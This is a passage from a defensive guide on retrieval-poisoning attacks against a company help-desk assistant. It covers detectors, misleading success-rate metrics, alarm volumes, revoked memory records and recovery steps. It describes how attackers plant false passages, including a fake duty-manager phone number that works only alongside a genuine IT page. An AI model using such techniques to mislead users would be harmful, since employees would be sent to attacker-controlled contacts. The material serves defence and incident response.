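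Chen and colleagues did not test TRACE against an attacker who adapts to it in their main experiments. They write that they have not validated it for single planted documents, and that their validation may not cover reworded target answers either. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents its model through an ordinary interface can't run it on that model.

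RAGForensics, an older method, starts from an answer that somebody has reported as wrong and asks a language model which texts caused it. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it detected 96% of attacks in about nine seconds per question. TRACE detected 99% in 1.2 seconds, but at a more sensitive setting that is likely to raise more false alarms than the balanced one. Nine seconds is fast enough if the company investigates only a few complaints a week.

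The answer log also allows a simpler test. An investigator repeats the question ten times, five times leaving out a different one of the five chunks the model received, and five times supplying just one of them. The single-chunk runs matter when several planted chunks make the same claim, because removing one leaves the others in place. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran similar tests on Natural Questions with five planted passages for each question. Of 92 answers that contained the attacker's answer, 91 did so with a single planted passage as the only source.

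### What a low attack success rate can hide

Researchers usually judge a defence by how far it reduces the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong show how misleading this can be. For each question, they saved four answers: from a clean index and a poisoned one, each with and without the defence. This let them see when a defence stopped an attack and when it caused a failure of its own. The net improvement is

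N = P − J

P is the share of questions for which the defence removed the attacker's answer, and J is the share for which the attacker's answer appeared only when the defence was on.

One test used an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and what it learned in training. Without the defence, planting one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions put the attacker's answer in 60 responses. TrustRAG removed that answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the removals would make it look as though TrustRAG had stopped a third of the attacks.

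Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 responses that had changed. Of the 20 removals, 16 were real. Only 6 of the 20 introductions were real, because the other 14 responses mentioned the attacker's answer but doubted or rejected it. A language model was also used to judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, and it counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it. TrustRAG was therefore helping a good deal, although it had looked useless. Some of the language model's judgements were uncertain, so its counts are approximate.

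A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by making the assistant's answers vague. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not tell whether 147 of the answers given with TrustRAG were correct, compared with 80 without a defence. An assistant that refused every question would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless to employees.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of responses that endorsed the false answer from 35% to 61%. Companies often add such a warning because it takes only a minute, but they should test it first.

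The number of planted passages can also reverse a result. One detector looked for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages. It caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA responses containing the attacker's answer when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when five were, probably because the planted passages all scored about the same and left no gap. CleanBase has the opposite weakness and does worse against a single planted passage, so a company should test any detector with one planted text and with several.

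#### Passages that need an honest partner

Some planted passages do harm only in combination with genuine ones. Suppose the IT page contains the correct instruction to report a stolen laptop to the duty manager. An attacker plants a staff notice with the name and telephone number of an invented duty manager. Neither text alone contains an instruction to call that number about a stolen laptop, but an assistant that reads both may give one.

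Dahal and Xiong tried this on 311 HotpotQA questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 27 responses contained the attacker's answer, but only 7 of those needed both the planted and the honest passage. With a 70-billion-parameter model, none of the 18 successful attacks needed both. These attacks seem much less reliable than a plain false statement, at least in the form tested.

They would still be hard for an auditor to find. The staff notice looks harmless by itself, and it has no near-copies for CleanBase to group. The investigator's tests could mislead her, because removing the honest IT page also makes the false number disappear. If removing either of two chunks corrects the answer, and neither chunk produces the false answer alone, she should check the facts in both.

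### A million chunks, five of them planted

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when planted text is rare. Suppose an index holds a million chunks, five of them planted, and a detector catches 99% of planted chunks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 10,000 legitimate chunks and at most five planted ones.

| | Chunks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 5 | 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 |
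| Honest | 999,995 | 999,995 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

4.95 / (4.95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.05%

About one alarm in 2,000 is real. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm needs 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and may miss the planted chunks after seeing so many harmless ones. To cut the false alarms to five, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless chunk in 200,000.

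Published detectors fall far short of that. CleanBase flagged 1.8% of the legitimate documents in Natural Questions, or about 48,000 of 2.68 million. It also found about 450 of the 500 planted documents, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were real. A real attacker might plant far fewer than 500, which would lower that share further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with TRACE and recommend it only as a first screen. At its balanced setting, TRACE would raise about 130 false alarms a day on 1,000 clean questions.

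The company can reduce the work by scanning only recent entries from sources that many people can write to. The next table assumes that all five planted chunks are among the entries the detector scans.

| Entries scanned | Chunks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 333 hours |
| Last 30 days, all sources | 40,000 | 400 | 1.2% | 13.5 hours |
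| Last 7 days, open sources | 2,000 | 20 | 20% | 50 minutes |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. The results improve because a larger share of the scanned chunks are planted. CleanBase would still have to compare each new entry with the rest of the index, but the reviewer would look only at groups that contain a new entry.

A narrow scan misses text planted before the period it covers, as well as a false statement from the HR department. The company might scan the whole index once, spread the review over several months, and then scan only new and changed entries. It also needs reliable dates and source names in the provenance records. Otherwise, an attacker could make a new ticket look like an old HR page.

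If two detectors made unrelated mistakes, requiring both to flag a chunk would cut 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98% of the planted chunks. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because an unusual but legitimate document may trigger both detectors, and an attacker can design one text to evade both.

### What survives when somebody deletes the source

Once a reviewer has confirmed that ticket 4471 is false, deleting it from the ticket queue is only the beginning.

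| Copy | Why it can survive | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks in the index | The connector hasn't processed the deletion | Source address in the provenance record |
| Cached answers | The cache is separate from the index | Chunk identifiers saved with each answer |
| Summaries and memories | The assistant wrote them in its own words | List of documents the assistant read |
| Text that employees pasted elsewhere | It has a new author and source | Search for the false claim |
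| Backups | Somebody made them before the deletion | Date of the backup |

The investigator has to keep searching until nothing new turns up. Suppose the assistant used the ticket in a summary, two cached answers drew on the summary, and an employee copied one of the answers to a team page. The cached answers don't list the ticket among their sources, so a search for its identifier finds only the summary. Searching for the summary's identifier then finds the answers. The team page has no link to the ticket, the summary or the answers, so the investigator has to search for the false number and for passages with a similar meaning.

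The company can keep a list of removed items instead of trying to edit every backup, and apply the list each time somebody restores a backup, before employees can search the restored index. The list should include source addresses and versions as well as hashes, because hashes can change when the company updates its parser.

#### Marking a record as invalid

Some systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for auditors. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems for AI agents stop using such records. They gave each system an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as a single reviewer approving a software release, and a new one that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the returned records to an agent, and checked whether the agent chose the safe action.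 The study used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

| System | What happened to the old policy |
|---|---|
| Graphiti | It carried a mark as invalid, but the search still returned it |
| Zep | The search returned it without showing the application the mark |
| mem0 | By default the search left it out if it had an expiry mark, but mem0 added no such mark when the change appeared only in ordinary text |
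| langmem | The new policy overwrote it in some scenarios and not in others |
| cognee | The system cleared out old material and took in the text again, so no revoked record remained |

Two of the five systems returned both policies. In every scenario, both systems ranked the old policy above the new one, and agents took the harmful action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of the records, so they could not tell which policy was invalid.

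Shen and colleagues' finding that no system handled every case is better supported than their claim that no system enforces revocation by default. That claim is a little too strong, because mem0's default setting left out records that already had an expiry mark.

The old policies in this study were genuine, but an administrator who marks a planted record as invalid faces the same problem. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records each time the agent reads them and withholds any it can identify as revoked or in conflict with their replacement. The guard works only if it can see a mark or if two records contain incompatible values, and a planted record may have no replacement to conflict with. The help-desk company should therefore delete planted text from anything the assistant can search and keep a copy as evidence where the assistant can't reach it.

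### Recovering from a planted ticket

Suppose ticket 4471 entered the index on 3 March, and an employee reports on 12 March that the assistant gave her a false number. The company should immediately tell all staff the correct number, because the technical work could take days.

An administrator then quarantines the source by hiding all index entries that came from the ticket queue and stopping its connector, so that no more tickets enter the index. If the log shows that only one account was involved, she can restore the other tickets within hours. Before anybody deletes anything, she saves the ticket, its chunks, their provenance records and the relevant logs.

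The investigator next uses the searches described above to find everything that came from the ticket, and removes it. She also checks the same author's other entries and whatever else arrived through the same connector in that period, since an attacker who opened one false ticket may have opened several.

Deleting these entries may be enough if the attacker used only an ordinary employee account. If the attacker had the ingestion password or access to the database, the company can't be sure which entries are genuine and has to rebuild the index. It should first replace the stolen passwords and tokens, or the attacker can get back in.

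The rebuild starts from a snapshot made before the attacker's first write. A snapshot from 11 March, the day before the complaint, would restore the ticket. The company needs one from 2 March or earlier, and if the intruder had the password as early as January, it needs one from before then. The pipeline then fetches later changes from the original sources and leaves out the quarantined items. It shouldn't copy newer entries from the old index, because the attacker may have altered them.

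Without a trustworthy snapshot, the company has to parse and embed everything again. At the speeds that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured, embedding a million chunks would take from 80 minutes to more than two days, depending on the model. Employees would need another way to get help in the meantime, perhaps a short list of HR and IT pages.

Before the assistant goes back into service, the company repeats the test questions and compares the answers and retrieved chunks with the results saved when it made the snapshot. It also asks the question the attacker targeted, in the wordings employees used. The false number should not appear in any answer, retrieved chunk, cached reply or memory. Changes caused by genuine new documents are fine, but somebody should be able to explain each one.

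The company then uses the answer log to find the employees it needs to warn. Suppose the model received the ticket, or something made from it, for 42 answers between 3 and 12 March, and 17 of those answers gave the false number. The company first contacts the employees who received those 17 answers, asks whether they called, and resets the password of anyone who did. For the other 25, it runs the questions again on the clean index and contacts the employees whose answers change in a way that matters. If the company had kept its log for only seven days, it could not identify anyone who asked before 5 March and would have to ask every employee whether they had called the number.
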